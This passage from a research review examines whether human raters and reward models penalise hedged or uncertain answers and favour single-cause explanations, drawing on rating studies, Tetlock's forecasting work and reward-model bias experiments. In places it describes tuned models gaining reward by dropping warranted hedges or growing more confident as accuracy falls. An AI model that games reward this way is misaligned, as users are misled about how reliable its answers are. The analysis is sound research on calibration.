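With so few participants, one person's choice moves most of these figures by four points, so small differences mean little. But the wide range shows that people distinguish between weaker and stronger hedges. The figures also show that adding a strengthener increases reliance only slightly, since 86% of participants already relied on answers with plain openings.

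The gap of more than 75 points between hedges and plain statements is far larger than anything in the preference datasets, because the game measured whether people looked up the answer, not which wording they preferred. A person can appreciate an honest "I'm not sure" and still sensibly look up the answer, which carried no penalty in this version of the game. A rater comparing two complete answers makes a different decision and could rate the honest one higher, so the game is good evidence of how people interpret wording but poor evidence of which wording they would reward.

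Further versions of the game added scores and feedback. Over 50 rounds, new participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When strengtheners appeared only on correct answers and hedges only on wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then used hedges and strengtheners correctly. Participants made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers early on, they made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Participants seem to have recovered more easily from needless hedges than from false confidence. Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably raised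 all of these scores.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs and gave them a similar game, half in English and half in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on English strengtheners 66% of the time, well below the earlier 89%. They relied on plain statements more than on strengtheners, as in the preference datasets. In Japanese, where polite speech is full of hedges, they relied on hedged answers more than they did in English. The penalty for a hedge therefore depends partly on the language, and English preference data may poorly predict what Japanese raters would choose.

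### Votes after real conversations

The largest and most recent evidence comes from HUMAINE, a project in which people compare AI models after talking to them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method. Each participant picks a topic and writes messages that go to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant says which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Unlike typical paid raters, participants judge answers to their own questions. Nearly three quarters of the conversations in the paper's data were requests for information.

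Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 49,383 votes on 51 models, using data up to June 2026. A language model scored features of the conversations, and the analysts used odds ratios to measure how much each feature changed a model's chance of winning.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a model that wins half its contests has odds of 1 to 1. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies those odds. In HUMAINE, it applies to a lead of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between two answers. An odds ratio of 0.91 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 0.91 to 1, and a chance of 50% into 0.91/1.91, or about 48%. Applied to otherwise even contests, the main results are:

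| Feature on which one answer leads | Odds ratio | Wins per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Substance** (how well it achieves the user's goal) | 1.28 | 56 |
| **Flattery and agreement** | 1.12 | 53 |
| **Length** | 0.96 | 49 |
| **Calibration** | 0.91 | 48 |

The figures for substance, flattery and length account for some models being better overall than others. Without that adjustment, the odds ratio for substance rises to 1.49, because models that achieve users' goals more often also tend to win for other reasons. Prolific does not say whether the 0.91 for calibration includes the same adjustment.

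Better calibrated answers did slightly worse, which Prolific interprets as raters penalizing appropriate hedging and rewarding ungrounded certainty. The report gives no margin of error for the 0.91 figure, but the margin for flattery, estimated from the same votes, runs from 1.10 to 1.15. A margin of similar width around 0.91 would stay well below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The greater uncertainty is about what the language model was scoring. Nobody can observe calibration in a single conversation, so a language model reading a transcript can at most judge whether the expressions of doubt look appropriate. It might give high marks to any answer that sounds careful, in which case the odds ratio of 0.91 measures a penalty on caution, whether or not the caution was warranted. Petrova and colleagues describe using GPT-4.1 to score task complexity, goal achievement, user satisfaction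 and engagement, but not calibration. The later report doesn't explain how the language model scored calibration. Inaccurate scoring would also tend to push an odds ratio toward 1, so the real penalty could be larger than reported. Prolific does not release the conversations, so outside researchers can't rescore them with a better definition of calibration.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in the report's findings. It makes money by recruiting people for research and AI evaluation, and both Hosking's and Zhou's teams hired participants through it. The report's claim that ordinary people reward substance over surface appeal helps advertise that business. But the calibration finding counts against the people Prolific recruits, so commercial interest gives little reason to doubt it.

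Using all its features, Prolific could predict only about 66% of participants' choices. To improve on this, the analysts asked a language model to explain a sample of choices. One proposed pattern was that people prefer answers that commit to a recommendation, which is close to the idea that raters reward confidence. When the analysts rescored the conversations for such patterns without knowing what participants had chosen, their predictions became slightly worse. The test covered several patterns together, so it doesn't rule out an effect of commitment, but it is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds right.

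*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 conversations between 21 language models and people from 74 countries, and found that users consistently preferred well-reasoned and nuanced responses. This is compatible with raters penalising doubt, because a nuanced answer can state exceptions, conditions or competing considerations without hesitation.

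Raters may give justified doubt so little credit partly because most of them pick a winner without noticing any difference in how reliable the two models are. In HUMAINE, participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety, a category that includes reliability and transparency, in 65% of comparisons, but they called a tie on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring out differences in trustworthiness.

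### A small penalty on doubt

Hedged texts won about 46 to 48 of every 100 comparisons in the preference datasets, and answers with a typical lead in calibration won about 48 of every 100 in HUMAINE. These figures measure different things, since the first is based on particular words and the second on a language model's assessment. Still, both are close to even, whereas the OpenAssistant reward model predicted that hedged texts would almost always lose.

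All three studies show a penalty for expressing doubt, but none clearly shows that raters prefer emphatic certainty. The evidence on strengtheners is thinner and less consistent. Raters in the preference datasets liked them slightly less than plain statements. Hosking's raters scored assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones, although the instruction used to produce the assertive answers also asked for persuasiveness and expertise. HUMAINE's results don't resolve this difference, because its calibration score doesn't separate a penalty for hedging from a reward for false certainty.

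If a developer trained a model on ratings like these, the model could raise its score most directly by no longer hedging. The trivia game suggests that this would still make it sound more confident. The change would also be harder to notice than if the model kept insisting it was right.

Other qualities can easily outweigh a penalty of this size. In HUMAINE, a typical lead in substance helps an answer about two and a half times as much as a typical lead in calibration hurts it, so a hedged answer that serves the user noticeably better should usually win. The penalty matters most when two answers are otherwise close, and close contests are becoming more common. Prolific estimates that surface qualities decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and nearly 9% in 2026, as the models' answers became more alike in substance. That estimate covers length and flattery, but a small dislike of doubt would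 also matter more as answers become more alike.

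## Whether people prefer one explanation to several

An answer can sound sure and still name three causes, so raters' mild dislike of doubt doesn't show that they prefer a single cause. Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters suggests a connection between sounding sure and favoring a single explanation. Experts who relied on one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many. Experts who argued both sides of a question tended to be less overconfident and to get less public attention.

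### Hedgehogs, foxes and fame

For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked experts from politics, universities, business and journalism to forecast political and economic events. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts from the same number of experts. The totals are probably consistent, because each question asked for three probabilities. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that an expert might have to divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

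Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always spreads probability evenly across the possible outcomes can be well calibrated but can't discriminate at all.

Tetlock used a 13-item questionnaire to tell hedgehogs from foxes. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces the items with rescaled weights, so that scores run from −54 for a complete hedgehog to 54 for a complete fox. In the most heavily weighted item, worth 7 points, experts read a description of Isaiah Berlin's two types and say where they place themselves. Experts move 5 points toward the hedgehog end if they agree that politics is close to having "parsimonious explanations", and 4 points if they say they make important decisions "quickly and confidently". They move 5 points toward the fox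 end if they say they can usually see how both sides of a conflict could be right.

The questionnaire therefore combines a preference for simple explanations with decisiveness and openness to disagreement. It also measures how experts think in general, not how many causes they gave for a particular event. An expert could score as a hedgehog mainly by being decisive, so the results can't show how much of the hedgehogs' poor forecasting came from relying on one explanation.

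Hedgehogs did forecast poorly. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores on a scale where experts as a whole get 0 and higher is better. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. The best statistical models, which extrapolated from past data, scored 0.07. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the book's major finding was that experts in general are overconfident and think they know many things they don't.

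Individual hedgehogs were less accurate than foxes, but when Tetlock averaged each group's forecasts, the two averages were about equally accurate. Collins reports that this happened because hedgehogs with different big ideas made different extreme mistakes, which partly cancelled out. An AI model that gave all its users the same single explanation would lose this benefit.

Considering more possibilities didn't always help. Tetlock had some experts split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' totals averaged 2.09. After the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. An answer that lists a dozen possible causes could mislead a reader in a similar way if each cause sounds plausible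 enough to explain much of the outcome.

Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less famous (r = .28). Squaring these correlations shows that balanced thinking shared about 14% of its variation with overconfidence and 8% with fame, so many balanced experts must still have been overconfident or famous.

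The .28 correlation is between balance and attention, so it doesn't show that audiences cause overconfidence by rewarding it. Combining it with the .37 correlation hardly helps, because the two together are consistent with a correlation between overconfidence and attention anywhere from about −0.8 to almost 1.

Even if overconfident experts get more attention, the attention may not have made them overconfident. Tetlock thinks causality "surely flows in both directions", since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek attention more eagerly. Either tendency could put more overconfident experts on television without making any expert more confident.

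Audiences also don't choose the guests. Time's *Nick Kristof says I get things right* quotes a column in which Nicholas Kristof blamed talent bookers and reporters for favouring experts who see things in black and white, but those bookers may misjudge what viewers want. Kristof also called fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy, which overstates the finding. Overcoming Bias describes the link between fame and poor forecasting as mild, and Tetlock told the interviewer Lehrer that the most consistent predictor was an expert's style of reasoning.

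Selection affects an AI model more than a television guest, because training makes the model produce more of what raters select. Tetlock's study is less relevant than it could be because it did not measure what audiences choose when only the number of causes differs. His experts also differed in tone. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe hedgehogs as more likely to say "moreover" than "however", and foxes as happy to say "maybe". A producer who avoided foxes might have disliked their tentative tone rather than their use of several causes.

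The study also tested forecasts, whereas people often ask AI models to explain things that have already happened. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) relays the argument that hedgehogs, the forecasters with one big idea, do better at conditional forecasts, such as how much a big stimulus would change GDP. The question of why a shop's sales fell is also partly conditional, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the roadworks. Tetlock's results are therefore a good reason to distrust hedgehogs, but a weaker reason to distrust every single-cause explanation.

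### How much evidence a second cause needs

Psychologists can vary the number of causes in an explanation while keeping its tone the same. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

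This may have been good reasoning. Suppose each disease affects 1 alien in 15, and having one disease doesn't change the chance of having another. Then 1 alien in 15 has the disease that causes both symptoms, but only 1 in 225 has both of the other two, so the single disease is 15 times as likely as the pair.

In her next experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The numbers varied, so the single disease was 15 times as likely as the pair for some students and a tenth as likely for others. In the latter case, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one disease of the pair, and 620 had the other. About 504 aliens would then have both (610 × 620 / 750), yet 39% of students chose the single disease.

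Lombrozo estimates that the students behaved as if the single disease started with a 4-to-1 advantage:

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × (frequency of the single disease / frequency of the pair)

If the pair is twice as common, the odds are 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, in favor of the single disease, so about 67% of students should choose it. In the experiment, 67% did. The formula is less accurate at the extreme, where it predicts 29% but the actual figure was 39%. Only 18 students saw each set of numbers, and the margin of error for the advantage runs from 2.3 to 6.

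The preference also seems to affect how people remember evidence. In a third experiment, students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease. When the pair was twice as common as the single disease, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that the choice most likely caused the overestimate, because students didn't overestimate the disease when it was the more likely explanation. A rater who has chosen a simple answer might similarly overestimate the evidence for it.

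The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo did the arithmetic for the students. She told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. The relevant pair was about one and a half times as common as the single disease, and only 17% of the group chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who had to work out the overlap themselves. Another group also had to work out the overlap but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group, 46% chose the single disease, which wasn't significantly different from 61%.

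Telling raters to pick the most likely explanation may therefore be less effective than showing them how likely each one is. By the same reasoning, people might accept a many-factor answer more readily if it includes the weight each cause deserves than if it only lists the causes. Some tasks may also make the probabilities easier to use. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that adults relied only on probability in a task where children favoured one cause.

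In Lombrozo's experiments, the more complex explanation always required two diseases at once. An answer that lists several factors can also claim that they all contributed, for example that the roadworks and the price rise both reduced sales. Or it can list them as alternatives, saying that the cause was either the roadworks or the price rise. Each added cause makes an "and" claim less likely to be entirely true but an "or" claim more likely to include the truth. The students had no "or" option, so their choices don't show whether people would mark down an answer that leaves the question open.

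### When people prefer more causes

A complex explanation may start out less likely but fit the evidence better. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate this with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or a wing and the engine both did. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance, independent of the others, the landing-system explanation starts out 1,000 times as likely. But suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. Johnson and colleagues assume that a crash with smoke is certain if the wing and engine failed, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance if the landing system failed. To update the odds, we multiply them by the ratio of those two chances:

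1,000 × (1/10,000) / 1 = 1/10

The double failure is now ten times as likely as the landing-system failure.

People rarely have numbers like these. Johnson and colleagues propose that people instead use two opposing shortcuts, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. They tested this with invented diseases in elves and other creatures, using a scale from −5 (favouring one disease) to 5 (favouring two). Participants favoured the elf with one disease (−2.19 on average) when asked which kind of elf they would be more likely to pick at random. Other participants favoured the elf with two diseases (1.41) when asked which was more likely to develop both symptoms. The problem gave no probabilities, so both groups were relying on the number of diseases.

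The subject also mattered. In a later study, 390 people judged which explanation was most likely for events in several fields. The table gives average scores on the same scale, so a score closer to zero means a weaker preference for one cause:

| | Physical events | Social events |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes always produce their effects** | −2.76 | −1.81 |
| **Causes produce their effects 80–90% of the time** | −2.15 | −1.22 |

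People still preferred a single cause for social events with unreliable causes, but less than half as strongly as for physical events with reliable ones. Questions about why a government fell or a shop lost customers concern social events of this kind, and an answer that gives only one explanation is likely to leave out something important.

The preference can reverse for explanations of real events. Lim (2018), in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*, contrasts Lombrozo's finding with 2017 research in which people preferred complex explanations. For that research, psychologists took 24 answers about history, law, public health and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects in plain language. Participants tended to rate answers higher when they gave more separate causes.

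Answers on Reddit differ in many ways, so the psychologists then ran a more controlled experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under its one-child policy, they wrote two explanations with different causes and made a third by joining the two. Each of the 90 participants read one of the three versions for each question. The joined explanations got higher ratings than the separate ones on all six questions, and 75 of the participants rated them higher on average.

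The joined explanations were also about twice as long and more detailed. Extra length alone made AI answers more convincing in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, so length could explain some of the preference. Participants saw the versions separately, whereas a rater compares two answers side by side and might notice that one is padded.

A preference for more causes doesn't guarantee better answers either. One explanation of China's growing population cited a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The psychologists suggest that people reading an explanation may take its causes as true and judge only whether they are enough to account for the event. If raters do this, training could teach a model to add plausible causes without checking them. Its answers would resemble a fox's but could still be overconfident by asserting more than the evidence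 supports.

Lombrozo's students had to work out which diseases an alien had, while the people reading about China judged whether an account seemed good. This difference in task may explain much of the disagreement. Lim proposes "complexity matching", in which people look for a complicated explanation when the event is complicated. The preference for simplicity also depends on how causes produce effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared one simple and one complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when the causes had to explain two independent effects, as in the alien problem. The preference was modest when two causes had to combine to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

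Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments with 2,820 people. Participants preferred simple methods both as explanations of an outcome and as ways to produce it. This preference often shrank and reversed when they learned how reliable or common the causes were.

According to *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes overall. For example, "The roadworks kept pedestrians away, which reduced sales" mentions two causes but leaves only the roadworks unexplained. If people treat this as a simple explanation, an answer could describe a long chain of events and still appeal to those who prefer a single explanation.

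### Patterns in preference data

None of these experiments used preference ratings of AI answers. Hosking's team asked models for simple or complex language, which is different from asking for one cause or several. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for the differences between answers that best predicted raters' choices, without deciding in advance what to look for.

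Movva and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned to describe these differences using 32 features for each dataset, with about four used per pair. A language model looked at pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another language model used the description to label new pairs, and the researchers kept only features whose labels matched the network's output better than chance.

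Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when both answers were equally long. As a check, they compared the features with reasons raters in one dataset had written for their choices. About 60% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

These are the features closest to confidence or single explanations:

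| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| **Reddit** | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| **PRISM** | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 points |
| **Community Alignment** | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point (not significant) |

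Movva and colleagues calculate the change by comparing how often raters choose an answer when it shows more of the feature than the other answer and when it shows less. If the two answers are otherwise equally likely to be chosen, a 14-point drop therefore means that raters choose the answer with more of the feature about 43% of the time and the other answer about 57%.

HH-RLHF is the collection of Anthropic conversations that Zhou and colleagues included in their count of hedges. Texts with hedges won about 47 times in 100 across their four datasets, so the penalty Movva and colleagues found is considerably larger. This is probably because the feature Movva and colleagues measured covers both expressing doubt and avoiding the question. "The roadworks probably did most of it" expresses doubt but answers the question, while "It's hard to say. What do you think?" avoids it. A rater could reasonably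 reject the second reply without disliking the "probably" in the first. Another feature in the same dataset supports this interpretation, since answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question gained 7 points.

Reddit users favoured definitive answers, along with informal language and personal anecdotes, whereas PRISM's raters marked down answers that asserted definitive opinions. PRISM's instructions encouraged raters to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. But they also penalised answers by 14 points when the model refused to give a personal opinion on controversial topics. The raters seem to have wanted a model that engaged with the question and remained balanced.

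Community Alignment and PRISM provide indirect evidence about whether raters prefer one cause to several. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the person's circumstances did about as well as definitive recommendations. These answers resemble many-factor answers because they consider more than one possibility, but "It depends on your budget" makes advice conditional, while "The price rise and the new rival both contributed" makes a claim about causes. PRISM's definitive opinions also differ from single-cause explanations, because someone can hold a firm opinion for many reasons.

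The figures are also correlations. Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for other differences between the answers, such as whether the definitive ones were more relevant or better informed. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so the results mostly concern advice and opinion. Raters might treat a definitive answer differently if they could check whether it was right.

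Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that predicts raters' choices even if the feature didn't cause them. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to avoid all uncertainty, when the raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. A model could similarly learn to avoid naming several causes if, for example, the answers in a dataset that did so usually rambled.

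Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers they see. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and the answers differed in tone and in willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. If both answers in a pair give the roadworks as the only cause, we can't tell from the rating whether the rater would have preferred an answer that also mentioned the price rise.

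The evidence that people prefer one explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they penalise doubt, and the results vary more with context. The penalty on doubt was small but appeared in all three studies of AI answers that differed in confidence. The preference for one cause is strong for invented diseases, weaker for social events, and reversed for some everyday explanations. The preference data also measure it only indirectly.

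## How reward models score hedged answers

Hedged texts were at a slight disadvantage in the preference datasets, winning about 46 to 48% of comparisons, but reward models penalize hedging much more consistently. When two copies of an answer differ only in a hedge, most recent models score the hedged copy lower nearly every time, and the penalty is often large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

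### From a weak correlation to a rule

If raters choose the hedged version of an answer over the plain one 47% of the time, the corresponding difference in Bradley-Terry scores is about 0.12. A reward model that learned exactly this would subtract 0.12 from the score of every hedged answer. Because it always gives the same answer the same score, it would rank the plain version higher in every pair that differed only in hedging, even though raters would choose the plain version only 53% of the time. But a penalty of 0.12 would seldom change the ranking when the answers also differed in quality. To find out how much hedging matters, researchers need to test whether a reward model scores correct hedged answers below incorrect plain ones.

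The penalty can also grow in training, because hedges are easier to recognise than errors. A reward model can detect "I'm not sure" even when it can't determine whether a date is correct. If hedged answers in the rating data tend to be evasive or wrong, marking down every hedge improves the model's predictions of the ratings.

Movva and colleagues warned that a model trained on the HH-RLHF data might learn to penalize all uncertainty, when raters may only have been rejecting unhelpful answers. If the hedged answers in the data are nearly always unhelpful, more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which of the two raters disliked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample.

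### Confidence scores on fixed answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on answer pairs from RewardBench, a public test set that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. They drew each score at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low confidence, and explained the scale in the prompt.

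When both copies contained the same answer, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high number. That is reasonable for the better answer in a pair, but they did the same for the worse one. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer far more often than they had without numbers, so the numbers sometimes outweighed quality.

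Leng and colleagues note that confidence scores rarely appear in reward models' training data, so raters' reactions to such scores can't fully explain the result. The models may have learned to penalize hedges and extended that penalty to low confidence scores. Or they may reward "Confidence: 9" because it resembles a good grade.

The researchers propose two remedies, both named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model on four copies of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both the better and the worse answer. If R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), training minimises

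−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The first term shrinks as a high confidence score adds more to the better answer's reward, and the second shrinks as a low confidence score adds more to the worse answer's reward. Leng and colleagues start from an existing reward model and use only pairs of answers that differ clearly in quality.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and changes how tuning uses its scores. Some prompts ask the language model to state its confidence. Software strips the number out, obtains a score r̂ for the bare answer, and compares it with Δ, a running average of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

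r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a final score of 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the final score only for answers that the reward model scores above average.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The figures are expected calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

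| | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary PPO** | 17.3 | 6.8 | 42.5 |
| **Ordinary reward model, with confidence prompts** | 22.2 | 9.6 | 54.8 |
| **PPO-M** | 12.1 | 2.7 | 39.9 |
| **PPO-C** | 4.6 | 3.2 | 34.9 |

Asking the model to state its confidence during tuning, while keeping the ordinary reward model, made calibration worse, as we would expect if the reward model favored high confidence scores. Both remedies reduced calibration error and kept accuracy within two points of ordinary PPO. Scores on a general conversation test changed little.

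But calibration error can fall just because the model lowers its confidence on every answer. A separate measure is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. On CommonsenseQA this was 58% with ordinary PPO, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C, and on SciQ both remedies lowered it. It improved elsewhere, for example from 52% to 60% when Mistral 7B was trained with PPO-M and worked through maths problems step by step. The remedies are better at correcting the overall level of confidence than at helping readers find the errors.

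This is partly because neither remedy uses an answer key, so both treat the better of two false answers as deserving high confidence. Another reason is that PPO-C's adjustment rises or falls linearly with stated confidence. An answer that the model expects to beat the average earns most at 10 out of 10, and any other answer earns most at 0, so a middle value such as 6 is never the best one to state.

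### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used words instead of numbers. They took questions about maths, general knowledge and reasoning from four existing tests and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model, they argue, should follow this order:

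r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A needless hedge may lower the score of a right answer, and a hedge should reduce the penalty for a wrong one, but correctness should always affect the score more than hedging does.

All five reward models they tested broke this order. The table averages the results over the four tests, before and after a correction that the researchers devised:

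| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat its direct copy: before | After | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAssistant DeBERTa** | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| **Skywork-Qwen 0.6B** | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| **Skywork-Qwen 8B** | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| **AllenAI-Llama 8B** | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
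| **Skywork-Llama 8B** | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

Before the correction, every model usually scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong one. The only exception on any single test was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged answer higher 63% of the time.

The accuracy columns matter more because they show whether hedging can make a right answer score below a wrong one. Accuracy is how often the right answer outscored a direct wrong one, and hedging the right answer lowered it by 22.6 points on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama 8B, which led a public leaderboard of reward models when the researchers tested it, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 27% of the time.

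The DeBERTa model is an older one from OpenAssistant, the project behind the reward model that gave Zhou and colleagues' hedged openings such low scores. It lost the least accuracy, but even without hedges it ranked right answers above wrong ones only about half the time, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The stronger models ranked right answers above wrong ones much more often, and adding a stock phrase removed much of that advantage.

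### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, averaged those for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations along which hedged and direct answers differ. Scaling it to length 1 gives p. For an answer with activations h, the correction is

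h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1 the corrected activations have no component left in that direction, so the score can't depend on it.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and each unit along the hedging direction lowers it by 2 points. A hedged answer 3 units along that direction loses 6 points, while a direct answer half a unit along loses 1. The correction adds back the lost points, which removes the 5-point gap between the two losses without retraining the reward model.

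As the table shows, the correction nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also began to score hedges differently depending on how well they could judge the question. A model still tended to favour the direct version of the right answer over the hedged version when it had ranked the direct right answer above the wrong one, but on average it favoured the hedged version when it had ranked them the wrong way round. Apparently, the general penalty on hedging had masked information in the activations about which questions were hard for the model.

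Removing a direction can also destroy information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured how strongly the label with the best score correlated with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. A similar correction raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the correction left Skywork-Llama 8B's correlation unchanged.

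### One stock hedge and well-judged doubt

The researchers put the same hedge on right and wrong answers, so it carried no information about which were right. A reward model could reasonably ignore such a hedge, but it had no good reason to let the hedge outweigh a right answer. The accuracy loss is therefore convincing evidence of a bias. But the experiment can't show whether reward models recognise justified doubt.

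The direction p might also represent something narrower than doubt, such as the phrase itself, a first-person opening or a few extra words. "The price rise probably contributed" expresses doubt without any of these features. Fein and colleagues checked this on RewardBench 2 by collecting 257 comparisons in which the correction changed the winning answer. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the new winners at 3.3 out of 10 and that of the old ones at 2.4. The correction therefore extends beyond the stock phrase, although the difference is modest and the ratings don't measure whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

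The ideal order applies only when someone knows the right answer. The shopkeeper's records don't show why sales fell, so the order gives no way to score "The roadworks caused the fall" against an answer that lists three causes and includes a "probably". Hedges are most useful on this kind of question.

Removing the penalty on hedges might also teach a language model to hedge everything. After the correction, two of the five reward models ranked right answers slightly more accurately when those answers were hedged, so a language model tuned on them could earn more reward by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by penalizing excess hedges. Longer captions can contain more hedges before the penalty applies, and each hedge over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty depends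 on the number of hedges, regardless of whether each one was warranted, so a caption that expresses honest doubt about a very blurry image could lose reward.

### When one correction feeds another bias

Correcting one bias can cause training to push the model toward another. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by tuning Llama 3.2 3B against the Skywork-Llama reward model while subtracting a penalty for length. At the strongest setting, the penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so a ten-token hedge lowered the score by 0.8 points.

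With the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have thought the penalty had worked. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

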